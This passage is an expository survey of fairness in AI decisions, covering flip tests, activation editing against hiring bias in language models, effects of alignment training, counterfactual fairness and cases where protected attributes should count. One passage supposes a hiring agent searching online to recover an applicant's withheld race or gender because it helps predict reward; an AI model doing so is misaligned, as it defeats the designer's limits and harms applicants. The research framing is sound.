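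A designer who had run only the simple test would have approved all these models. The results of a flip test apply only to prompts like the ones it used, and reading the model's explanations does not make up for a narrow test.

### Training on paired inputs

A designer can also build the flip test into training. The model receives two copies of a CV, x and x′, that differ only in what they indicate about the attribute. Training then minimises

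task error + λ × (p(x) − p(x′))²

where p is the model's probability of recommending an interview and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.48, the penalty is λ × 0.0144. It is zero only when they are equal.

There is little direct evidence about how well targeted training works in hiring. Karvonen and Marks say only that it might eventually help. The closest evidence comes from Demir and colleagues, whose reward-based training on paired prompts slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it.

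The choice of training pairs limits what the model can learn. If the CVs in each pair differ only in name, nothing in training teaches the model to ignore an applicant's college. If the pairs contain only CVs, what the model learns may not carry over to prompts that also include a careers page. To make decisions independent of college, the designer needs pairs of CVs that list different colleges, and has to decide which colleges count as equivalent.

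### Editing the model's activations

The fourth measure changes the model's activations, which are the internal numbers that make up its representation of the text at each layer. Unlike adversarial training, this works on a model that already exists. Karvonen and Marks did it as follows:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
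2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each component by its standard deviation, so that highly variable components do not dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. When the model reads new text, calculate how far each activation v extends along u. This is the projection ⟨v, u⟩, found by multiplying matching components and adding the results.
4. Replace that projection with a fixed value.

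The simplest fixed value is zero. This is called projecting out the direction:

v′ = v − ⟨v, u⟩u

The alternative is to shift the projection to a neutral value b, halfway between the two groups' average projections:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Real activations have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let u be (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a CV produces the activation (5, 7.5) with a typically White name and (2, 3.5) with a typically Black name. The projections onto u are 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 9 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 4. If these are also the groups' averages, b is 6.5.

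| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (5, 7.5) | (2, 3.5) |
| Direction projected out | (−0.4, 0.3) | (−0.4, 0.3) |
| Shifted to the neutral value | (3.5, 5.5) | (3.5, 5.5) |

Both edits make the two versions identical, so later layers cannot distinguish them. But projecting out leaves a projection of 0, far outside the usual range of 4 to 9, and later layers may not work properly with such an unusual input. Shifting moves each activation by only 2.5. In early trials, projecting out worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks therefore used shifting, for race and gender together, at every layer and token.

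This resembles the fixed middle value that a commenter on Holtman's model-editing proposal suggested. But the example is idealised, because two versions of a real CV also differ in other directions. Editing along one line can leave those differences in place, much as matching the groups' average scores left a difference in their spread.

### What the edit achieved and what it cost

Shifting reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them, including the realistic prompts where instructions had failed. Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race by removing the names and adding a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White. Shifting removed most of this gap, even though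 its directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and not just responding to its prestige.

The table shows two costs. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Applicants accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
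| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups are the same size, raising one group's rate by 12 points to match the other's raises the overall rate by only 6. Doing this for both race and gender raises it by at most 12. The rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient with everybody. In the simple test, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

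An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot normally make this edit, because it has no access to the activations. The model's developer would have to do it.

### Alignment training and its effect on hiring

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use alignment training to teach it to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examined how alignment training affects hiring decisions.

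One study tested 29 language models, 20 with alignment training and 9 without, on CVs for 177 occupations. Each CV stated the applicant's gender, race and whether they had a disability. Every model made 70,800 choices between two applicants with different qualifications, and a regression separated the effect of each attribute from the effects of the qualifications. The aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, which means a woman would be chosen over such a man about 53 times in 100. They also chose Black applicants 8% more often than White applicants, and disabled applicants 6% less often than applicants without a disability.

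Employers in earlier field experiments gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer, while women received 4% more. The models instead favored Black applicants. They also penalized disabled applicants less than the employers did and favored women more.

Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their earlier versions to isolate the effect of alignment training. The advantage for women grew by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. These increases are smaller relative to the effects of qualifications. The last two columns of the table divide each effect by the effect of one year of education.

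| Attribute | Change in odds, before alignment | Change in odds, after alignment | In years of education, before | In years of education, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.6% | +13.5% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | +1.9% | +10.1% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Before alignment training, the models chose almost at random, so nothing on the CV had much effect. Training increased the weight of every qualification by between 235% and 352%. Relative to the weight of education, the advantages for women and Black applicants barely changed, and the disability penalty fell. The aligned models penalize disabled applicants more in absolute terms, but the results do not show that alignment training made group membership much more important relative to merit.

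Wang and colleagues think the training data may explain why disability fares worst. They examined 110,295 safety-related examples used to train the Olmo 3 models. Examples advocating equal standing for disabled people were 34% less common than equivalent examples about gender and 40% less common than those about race. Activations at the final layer of the largest Olmo model showed a matching pattern, in which alignment training had shifted the effect of the labels "female" and "Black" towards selection and the effect of "disabled" slightly against it. The explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not test whether training a model on more balanced data removes the penalty.

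Behavioural tests were enough to detect the effects here. But testing only before alignment training would have shown much smaller effects, and testing only for bias against women and Black applicants would have missed the disability penalty. Each attribute needs its own test for bias in both directions, repeated after every round of training.

The direction of a bias also varies, so a designer cannot cancel it with a fixed correction. Keita and colleagues' models gave men higher salary estimates, although most hiring tests find an advantage for women. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), racial bias in CV screening reversed between generations of models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the prompt frames the task and on gendered language in the job description.

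### Estimates of competence inside the model

A model might also associate a group with lower competence without this affecting any decision in a test. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such associations in three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They averaged the models' activations for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The result is an expertise direction, e. The projection of a user's message onto e gives an expertise score:

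E = ⟨h, e⟩/‖e‖

where h is the activation at the end of the message and ‖e‖ is the length of e.

This direction affects what the models do. In a hiring test, Gemma-2-2B normally accepted 50% of applicants. Adding a multiple of e to its activations raised this to 75%, and subtracting one lowered it to 25%.

They then asked the models 2,000 work-related questions and added a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Expertise scores varied with the stated group, though not in a consistent direction. Gemma-2-2B had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, and Gemma-2-9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. They measured behaviour by the reading level of the answers, calculated from sentence length and word difficulty. Reading level hardly changed with race or gender, though users who said they had a high income got more complex answers.

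So a model can pass a behavioural test while its internal estimate of competence depends on the user's group. However, reading level is a narrow measure, and the answers may have differed in other ways. The evidence from hiring is even weaker. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that internal signals differed between groups even though hiring rates did not, but the detailed results in their appendix show no significant difference in either. Gemma-2-2B's average expertise scores for the four groups of applicants were all between 34.9 and 35.1. Adding a multiple of e changed decisions, which shows that a large enough difference would matter, but it does not show that the differences between groups are that large.

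An internal difference is therefore a reason to test more, not proof of unfair decisions. It would be more useful if it could predict which models will become biased in realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks tried to predict this and found a suggestive correlation between race- and gender-related features inside a model and its later bias. But they compared only a few models, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

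### Agents that recover what the designer withheld

An agent with a memory or a search tool chooses some of its own observations, so it may obtain an attribute that the designer removed from the original input. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (*From Personalization to Prejudice*, 2025) tested this with a recruiting agent built on GPT-4.1 models. They simulated 1,000 recruiters, each with a record of past shortlists. The agent used this record to expand the recruiter's request, retrieve 20 candidates and re-rank them. In 60.5% of cases, the expanded request mentioned a gender preference that the agent had inferred from the recruiter's past choices.

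The table shows men's share of attention, which counts candidates near the top of the list more heavily. Each cell gives the share in the retrieved list, then the share after re-ranking.

| Set-up | Recruiters who had chosen men | Recruiters who had chosen women |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved list with 10 men and 10 women | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.52, 0.40 |
| Expanded request written without gender | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.37, 0.30 |
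| Expanded request written with gender | 0.61, 0.69 | 0.26, 0.21 |
| Gender words removed from memory and candidates' biographies | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The two kinds of recruiter often hire for different professions, so the changes within each cell are more informative than the differences between columns. When the retrieved list was balanced, re-ranking moved men up for recruiters who had chosen men and down for those who had chosen women. Leaving gender out of the request did not stop this, but removing gender words from the memory and the biographies almost did, by this measure. Gharat and colleagues also counted how often a less relevant candidate ranked above a more relevant one of the opposite sex. Re-ranking made this worse in 77% of cases with the full text and in 57% after the removal, which had missed words such as "actress" and "husband".

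Memory can also preserve a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that infers once that a person is "likely low income" and then uses this in every later interaction. The person cannot easily get the error corrected because it appears in no official record. Designers also cannot rely on the agent to ignore such notes when they are irrelevant. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that agents carry stored personal details into unrelated tasks and often have no reliable way to reject them.

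Search tools raise the same problem, although direct evidence is lacking. An agent that receives a CV without a name could search for the applicant's unusual combination of employers and find a profile with a photograph. Any search about the applicant could reveal gender or race, even if the agent is not looking for them. If the attribute helps the agent predict its reward, the agent also has an incentive to look for it. The designer would therefore have to redact the CV, every search result and every note the agent saves. An activation edit might cover all of these automatically because it applies to everything the model reads, but Karvonen and Marks did not test it on agents with tools or memory.

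An agent that uses search and memory is also harder to test. Changing the name on a CV does not change what is online about the applicant, so a flip test with live search may compare a real person with someone who does not exist. The tester needs a simulated set of search results and memories for each version of the applicant, and must run the agent from the first query to the final decision.

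## Deciding what stays fixed when the attribute changes

Anyone who tests an agent on a second version of an applicant has to decide what that version's CV, memories and search results contain. Every invariance requirement needs a similar decision. The requirement "the decision must not depend on race" is incomplete until someone specifies what else would have been different if the person's race had been different, and no one can determine that from data alone.

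### The same data, different counterfactuals

In the lending example, members of group A = 1 earn 10 more on average. Under the income rule, Income = 30 + 10A + U, group membership causes this gap, so an applicant from group A = 0 with an income of 40 would have earned 50 in the other group.

But suppose everyone in group A = 1 lives in the north, everyone in group A = 0 lives in the south, and northern employers pay everybody 10 more. The lender's data would be identical. If group membership has no effect on where people live, changing this applicant's group would leave them in the south, still earning 40.

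Under the first account, a single cut-off at 45 is counterfactually unfair to a fifth of all applicants, and the averaging rule, which in effect sets cut-offs of 40 and 50 for the two groups, is fair. The second account reverses these verdicts. With the single cut-off, every applicant would get the same decision in the other group. With the separate cut-offs, the applicant on 40 is approved but would have been refused in group A = 1 with the same income. Everyone who earns between 40 and 50, again a fifth of all applicants, would get a different decision in the other group.

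More data might not determine the counterfactual income. If a few members of group A = 0 lived in the north, the lender could check whether they earned as much as their neighbours. If they did, region would explain the gap. But region could be an effect of group membership, for example because northern landlords had long refused tenants from group A = 0. In that case, the applicant would have lived in the north if they had belonged to the other group, and their counterfactual income would again be 50.

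| What explains the income gap | Counterfactual income of the applicant on 40 | One cut-off at 45 | Cut-offs at 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 50 | Unfair | Fair |
| Region, which group membership does not affect | 40 | Fair | Unfair |
| Region, which group membership does affect | 50 | Unfair | Fair |

### How much a wrong model matters

A designer who has to guess at the causal model can at least estimate how much a wrong guess would matter. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for doing this for unmeasured confounding, which occurs when a factor missing from the model influences two of the variables in it.

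They returned to the law students that Kusner and colleagues had studied. In their guessed model, race affects both earlier grades and the entrance exam, and grades also affect the exam. If some hidden factor, such as family circumstances, affects both scores, this model may misjudge how much better grades would have raised a student's exam score. Their test works as follows:

1. Fit the guessed model, and train a predictor that uses only the individual parts of the two scores. If the guess is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
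2. Fit a second model in which the two individual parts have a correlation p, as they would if a hidden factor affected both.
3. Use the second model to work out what each student's scores would have been if their race had been different.
4. Give those scores to the predictor, and average the squared change in its predictions.

The designer cannot determine p from the data, so they try a range of values and ask experts how strong a hidden factor could plausibly be. With more than two inputs, an algorithm searches for the set of correlations, up to a chosen limit, that makes the predictor most unfair. Kilbertus and colleagues used this version on a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. They predicted employees' health from satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute.

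In both cases, unfairness rose quickly once they allowed a small correlation, then mostly levelled off. It stayed below the figures for two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. This comparison is less reassuring than it looks because they measured different quantities. The fair predictor's figure is how much its predictions changed with a person's race, while the ordinary predictors' figures are how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's.

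The method also covers only hidden factors that link the inputs to each other. In the lending example, region is linked to group membership and income, which the method does not cover, so a lender could do well on this test and still get every counterfactual income wrong.

### Labelling the paths at Berkeley

Even a designer who knows what causes what has to decide which effects of the attribute should count. Path-specific methods make this choice explicit, because someone has to label each causal path from the attribute to the decision as fair or unfair.

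The standard example is Berkeley's graduate admissions, where women applied more often than men to the departments that were harder to get into. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) note in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that within departments women did about as well as men, and sometimes slightly better.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, draws two routes from gender to admission, one direct and one through choice of department. He treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. If we consider the route through department fair, as Chiappa and Gillam do, the admission rates show little evidence of unfairness to women.

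To measure the direct effect, a researcher asks how the university would treat women if their choice of department were held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that the answer helps much in judging whether admissions are fair when men and women choose different departments. More men than women apply to study mathematics partly because people grow up thinking of it as a male subject, and this pattern is one of the things that opponents of sex discrimination want to change.

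Labels also depend on how detailed the graph is. A single arrow from gender to department could stand for personal interest, discouragement by teachers, or a well-founded fear of being unwelcome. A designer who considers only the last two unfair needs a separate variable for each influence and data on all three. If the university decides how many places each department has, a critic could accept that women choose departments freely and still object to how the university distributes those places.

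*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an admissions committee deciding which effects of race are fair. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation for college and their admissions test scores. The committee might accept the influence of race through preparation but reject its influence through access to test coaching, even though both begin with the same unequal opportunities. This distinction may be defensible, since a college needs students who can do the work, but no admissions data could show that it is correct.

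For Bothmann and colleagues, the underlying question is who should bear responsibility for the consequences of a protected attribute, and they see this as a matter for political debate and legislation. They also argue that labelling some paths as fair does not match what many current laws require, so they would remove every effect of the attribute. If nobody with political authority labels the paths, whoever draws the graph will do so by default.

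### Can anyone change only a person's race?

All these methods assume that a protected attribute is distinct from its effects. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects this assumption for race.

The objection is conceptual rather than practical. An experimenter can change the name on a CV, and in a 1984 television sketch the comedian Eddie Murphy wore white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treated a white man. Kohler-Hausmann argues that these tricks change only the signs of race. According to social constructivists, racial categories are the product of slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, and institutions still maintain them. A person's race therefore affects how others interpret everything else about that person. If so, it is a mistake to talk about two people who are identical except for race.

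Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop this into an objection to causal graphs. Such graphs assume modularity, which means that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. They use Catholicism as an example. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, not causes or effects of it. But a modular graph that treats them as effects implies that every Catholic could start attending synagogue on Saturdays instead, without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. They argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as who applies to study mathematics, are likewise part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society.

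Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of attached earlobes to argue against defining "sex" in the graph as only physical features. Refusing applicants because of their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but not wrong in the way that sex discrimination is. They think the difference comes from the social patterns around sex, which the graph treats as separate effects. A model that isolates the physical features therefore leaves out the reason sex is protected.

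Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social category that people keep using to fight injustice, it arguably cannot be varied apart from that purpose. This leaves the view that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They ask designers who still want to use counterfactuals to write down what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed and why, and whether other choices would change the verdict.

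Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are wrong to describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race and keeping everything else the same, because Kusner and colleagues recompute everything that race affects. But recomputing the effects does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that no one can separate race from its effects.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

One reply is that we only need to change how others perceive a person's race, not the race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers who study causal effects. Kusner and colleagues made a similar suggestion, but Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not agree on what they perceive race to be.

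Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks this reply is partly right. An employer's perception can explain why an applicant did not get a job, but not why the applicant has fewer qualifications, because that happened before the two met. Weinberger therefore keeps race in the causal model and proposes that experimenters manipulate a signal of it.

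In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. Because the names mattered only as signals of race, the researchers avoided some disproportionately African American names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people in a survey did not perceive as African American.

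Weinberger argues that this is compatible with race being a social construct. A painting's authenticity affects its price only because society values originals. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test this, but a researcher can change the label and see what buyers offer, even though authenticity is more than a label.

This is a good defence of the flip test. When a tester changes the name on a CV, the screening agent receives a different signal, and the tester does not have to imagine the applicant living a different life. The defence gives much less support to the lender's counterfactual incomes. The applicant who earns 40 would have earned 50 only if membership of the other group had changed their education, work or pay, and changing a signal on the loan form provides no evidence about that. Weinberger limits the proposal to cases where people or institutions detect someone's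 race, and leaves aside harder cases such as redlining.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a more general reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They think both sides wrongly assume that race and the things that make it up must appear in the same graph. Suppose someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because the object is red, and also because it is crimson. These explanations belong to two models, one with broad colours and one with exact shades, and both models give the same result for what would happen if the object were blue. Nobody would try to change the shade from crimson to cyan while keeping the object red.

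Similarly, a broad model can include race, while a more detailed model includes its social and physical components. Changing someone's race then always means changing some of those components, as one should expect.

Someone still has to list the components. Suppose a CV mentions a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. A tester should change the degree along with the name if it is a component of race, but keep it if it is a separate qualification. A screening agent could pass one version of the test and fail the other. Mossé and colleagues accept this, and see their framework as a way to state such assumptions precisely enough for people to dispute them. That seems to me the right standard for any counterfactual test, because the result depends on whether the list of components is right.

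### A world in which the attribute has no effects

Bothmann and colleagues use a fictitious world where people keep their protected attributes but the attributes have no effects, so they avoid asking what a person would have been like as a member of another group.

One approach starts from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. Before anyone trains a model, people outside machine learning have to decide which quality makes two people equal for the purpose of the decision, which attributes are protected, and how treatment should vary with that quality. In a bail decision, the relevant quality might be a defendant's chance of reoffending. If society decides not to hold defendants responsible for the effects of racial profiling, the relevant quality becomes their chance of reoffending in a world without those effects.

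The designer approximates this world by altering the data, including the recorded outcomes, then trains and evaluates the model on the altered data. Bothmann and colleagues call decisions unfair rather than models, since a model only predicts. Decisions based on a model that predicts badly in the altered data can be unfair because they may treat unequal people as equals. Invariance alone is therefore not enough to meet this standard. For example, a lender that approved people by lottery would fail it while still satisfying counterfactual fairness.

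In the lending example, the proposal removes the effect of group membership, which makes the income rule the same for everybody but does not determine which rule to use. Everyone's income could be 30 + U, as in group A = 0, or 40 + U, as in group A = 1, or 35 + U. With a cut-off of 45, the lender would approve 20, 40 or 30 in 100 from each group, respectively. Someone has to decide whether removing the income gap means raising the poorer group's income or lowering the richer group's.

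Constructing the fictitious world also requires the same causal judgements as before. If region explains the gap and group membership does not affect region, there is nothing to remove, and average incomes stay 10 apart. Nobody can observe the fictitious world to check the altered data, and Bothmann and colleagues assess only qualitatively whether the alterations are plausible.

The constructivist objection applies only partly to the proposal, since it does not switch anyone's race. But the proposal still separates race from its effects, and if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a world without those effects would not contain race as we know it. They might not object to that result, because they think opposing discrimination is meant to change what such categories mean.

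### Fair policies that every stakeholder would reject

Suppose that everybody agrees on the causal model and the labels. Nilforoshan and colleagues asked what happens when a decision-maker then obeys a causal definition of fairness. In their main example, a college has a limited number of places, and each stakeholder values admitting an applicant with characteristics x at

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if x belongs to the target group, otherwise 0)

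The target group might be one underrepresented in higher education. Stakeholders can have different values of λ, but none is negative, so they all want more graduates and don't object to more diversity.

A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy that every stakeholder would prefer and that is possible with the same number of places. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each causal definition of fairness tested was strongly Pareto dominated, because another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

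They prove that the same thing happens for almost every possible population, under these conditions:

- Stakeholders agree about which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about comparisons between groups.
- Every group includes some applicants worth admitting.
- The value of applicants varies smoothly, with no cluster of people at exactly the same value.
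- For definitions that change the attribute, a person's actual value does not determine their counterfactual value.

"Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a population drawn at random would practically never be one. The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and a causal version of equalized odds. One weaker definition requires rejected applicants from every group to have had the same chance of graduating if admitted. Policies that meet it can avoid being dominated in general, though not in the college example.

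The theorem does not imply that every group is worse off. Suppose the lender can make 60 loans and allocates them by lottery, 30 to each group. On average, 18 borrowers from group A = 1 and 12 from group A = 0 repay. A lender that could identify repayers might instead make 29 loans to group A = 1 and 31 to group A = 0, and all 60 borrowers would repay. Every stakeholder of the kind described above would prefer this, but group A = 1 would get one fewer loan.

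The lottery is a realistic comparison because counterfactual fairness requires one in the college example. Suppose that any applicant, whatever their test score, might have had any score as a member of the other group. Take the applicant with the best chance of admission, say 30%. Counterfactual fairness requires this person's possible counterparts in the other group to have an average chance of 30% too. Since nobody's chance is higher than 30%, each counterpart must have exactly 30%. These counterparts include everyone in the other group, and the same reasoning applies in reverse, so all applicants have the same chance regardless of their scores. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could select by age but would still have to ignore test scores.

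Nilforoshan and colleagues note an exception. If a change of race would move everyone's score by the same number of points, the college can use two cut-offs that many points apart. The lender does this with its cut-offs of 40 and 50, so neither the domination theorem nor the lottery result applies to it. Percentile matching, which Zhang and colleagues used in the opioid study, is also exempt under its own assumptions, because it gives each person a single counterfactual value. But Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact relationships to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. A designer who assumes such a relationship to avoid the lottery is relying on the part of the causal model that no one can check against data.

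A defender of causal fairness could also object to the choice of stakeholders, who care only about which applicants get in. They don't include anyone who thinks it wrong to decide differently because of a person's race, whatever the results. Someone with that view can consistently prefer the dominated policy, though in the college example this means preferring a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather choose the policy with the best expected results, counting diversity among those results. Their approach puts fairness back into the reward, which requires someone to choose λ.

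## When the attribute should count, and what the law requires

Some decisions should depend on a protected attribute, and requiring invariance in those cases can harm the people it was meant to protect. People who argue about causal models and path labels assume that the attribute should not affect the decision.

### Hiding sex can hide risk

Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a doctor who ignored sex would investigate the wrong people. In an invented example, a disease affects 20 in 1,000 women and 2 in 1,000 men, and a symptom appears in 90% of people who have the disease and 10% of people who do not. Of 1,000 women, 18 have the disease and the symptom, and 98 have the symptom alone, so a woman with the symptom has a 16% chance of having the disease. A man with the symptom has a 2% chance. A diagnostic agent that cannot tell men from women has to use the pooled figure,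 which is 9% if it sees equal numbers of men and women.

Suppose the agent orders a scan whenever the chance is at least 10%. If it knows patients' sex, it scans the women with the symptom and finds 18 cases per 1,000 women. If it doesn't, it scans nobody. Men gain nothing from this, because the agent doesn't scan them in either case.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a similar problem in criminal justice. COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, does not take gender into account. In data from Broward County, Florida, more than 60% of men with a score of seven reoffended, but fewer than 50% of women with that score did. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point difference persisted across the range of scores.

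Suppose a judge thinks that preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm. Detention is then worthwhile when the chance of a crime is at least 50%. A judge who treats everyone with a risk score of seven alike will detain women whose risk is below 50%. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a rule using gender could detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety. This better rule fails the flip test, which the gender-neutral score passes.

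Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), its Supreme Court approved this practice in sentencing because it made the scores more accurate. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, so the court did not decide whether the practice violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

A man could still object that a judge may detain him when a woman with an identical record would go free. The argument from accuracy also depends on how well the records reflect behaviour. If police arrest women less readily than men for the same conduct, part of the difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this problem for race, since police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. They suggest predicting violent offences instead, because those records are probably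 less biased. Without such a check, the argument used to lower women's scores could also be used to raise those of Black defendants.

### Accommodating a disability

Suppose an employer gives applicants 40 minutes for a skills test, and a blind applicant's screen-reading software makes each question take 50% longer. An agent that gives everyone 40 minutes and ranks them by score treats disabled and non-disabled applicants alike, but the blind applicant's score partly reflects the speed of the software. The agent has to know about the disability to give this applicant a fair limit of 60 minutes. US and EU law both require employers to make reasonable accommodations of this kind.

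Once a disabled applicant has had extra time on a test, the agent can rank the scores without knowing who is disabled. The time limit should therefore depend on disability, but the ranking should not. A designer can use separate programs for the two decisions and give information about disability only to the one that sets the time limit.

### Difference awareness in language models

Language models answer so many kinds of questions that a general rule against distinguishing between groups will often be wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) cite Claude incorrectly saying that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike.

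They built eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the correct answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats the groups the same. Four sets test facts, including US law. For example, a clothing shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it has to consider accommodating a hijab. The other four test value judgements, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

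Let A be the number of times a model picks the right group when the groups differ, out of 1,000 questions. Let F be the number of times it picks either group when it should have treated them the same. The two measures are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A model that picks the right group 600 times and wrongly distinguishes between groups 300 times scores 0.60 on the first measure and 600/900, or 0.67, on the second. Random guessing scores one third on both.

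Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on existing fairness tests, but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Models with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When Wang and colleagues gave three of the larger models standard instructions to be unbiased, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now said that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged the models to notice differences improved difference awareness but worsened contextual awareness.

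The models are old, and the questions are narrower than real use and leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently. The value judgements are open to dispute, since one set treats it as correct that some underrepresented groups deserve extra recruitment efforts. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise against averaging the eight sets into one score. The factual questions are harder to dismiss, because a wrong answer about the law isn't useful even if it seems fair.

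### Invariance for some decisions

None of this counts against invariance where people have good reason to demand it. Holtman's business owner must ignore gender when deciding how well to serve a customer, but may consider it when deciding how many changing rooms to build. On half of Wang and colleagues' questions, a model is likewise penalised for distinguishing between groups.

A usable requirement has to name the decision as well as the attribute, and list any exceptions. For example, a designer can build and test the requirement "The agent must not consider sex when ranking applicants, except where a job lawfully requires it." A broader rule such as "The agent must ignore sex" would make the agent worse at answering questions about maternity leave. Similarly, an activation edit that removes gender from hiring decisions might damage the model's medical advice, so a developer would need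 to switch it on only for hiring.

People disagree about which decisions should take a protected attribute into account. Hardly anyone objects to a cancer screening programme that considers sex. Bail is a harder case, because the state would be taking away someone's liberty partly for a characteristic they did not choose.

### Employers who could not see the names

Hiding information from human recruiters does not always help the people it is meant to help. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated a programme in which the French public employment service removed names and other identifying details from résumés. Firms could choose whether to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned those that did to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority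 candidates.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that firms volunteered for the programme. Employers who want to discriminate have little reason to join, so the participants were probably already treating minority candidates comparatively well. The second is that anonymity stopped employers from making allowances for weak points in a minority candidate's résumé.

Suppose an employer interviews anyone who scores at least 55. It deducts 20 points for a long period of unemployment, but only 10 if the applicant's name suggests that discrimination may have prolonged it. Two applicants with long periods of unemployment would each score 70 without the deduction. If the employer sees their names, the minority applicant scores 60 and gets an interview, while the other scores 50 and does not. If the names are hidden, both score 50 and neither gets an interview.

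The lender's two rules differ in the same way. An employer who makes allowances treats the same record as better evidence of ability when it comes from a disadvantaged group, as the averaging rule does with income. If applications are anonymous, the employer has to use a single cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotally that some judges make a similar allowance by mentally discounting women's risk scores. The judges could not do this without knowing the defendant's sex.

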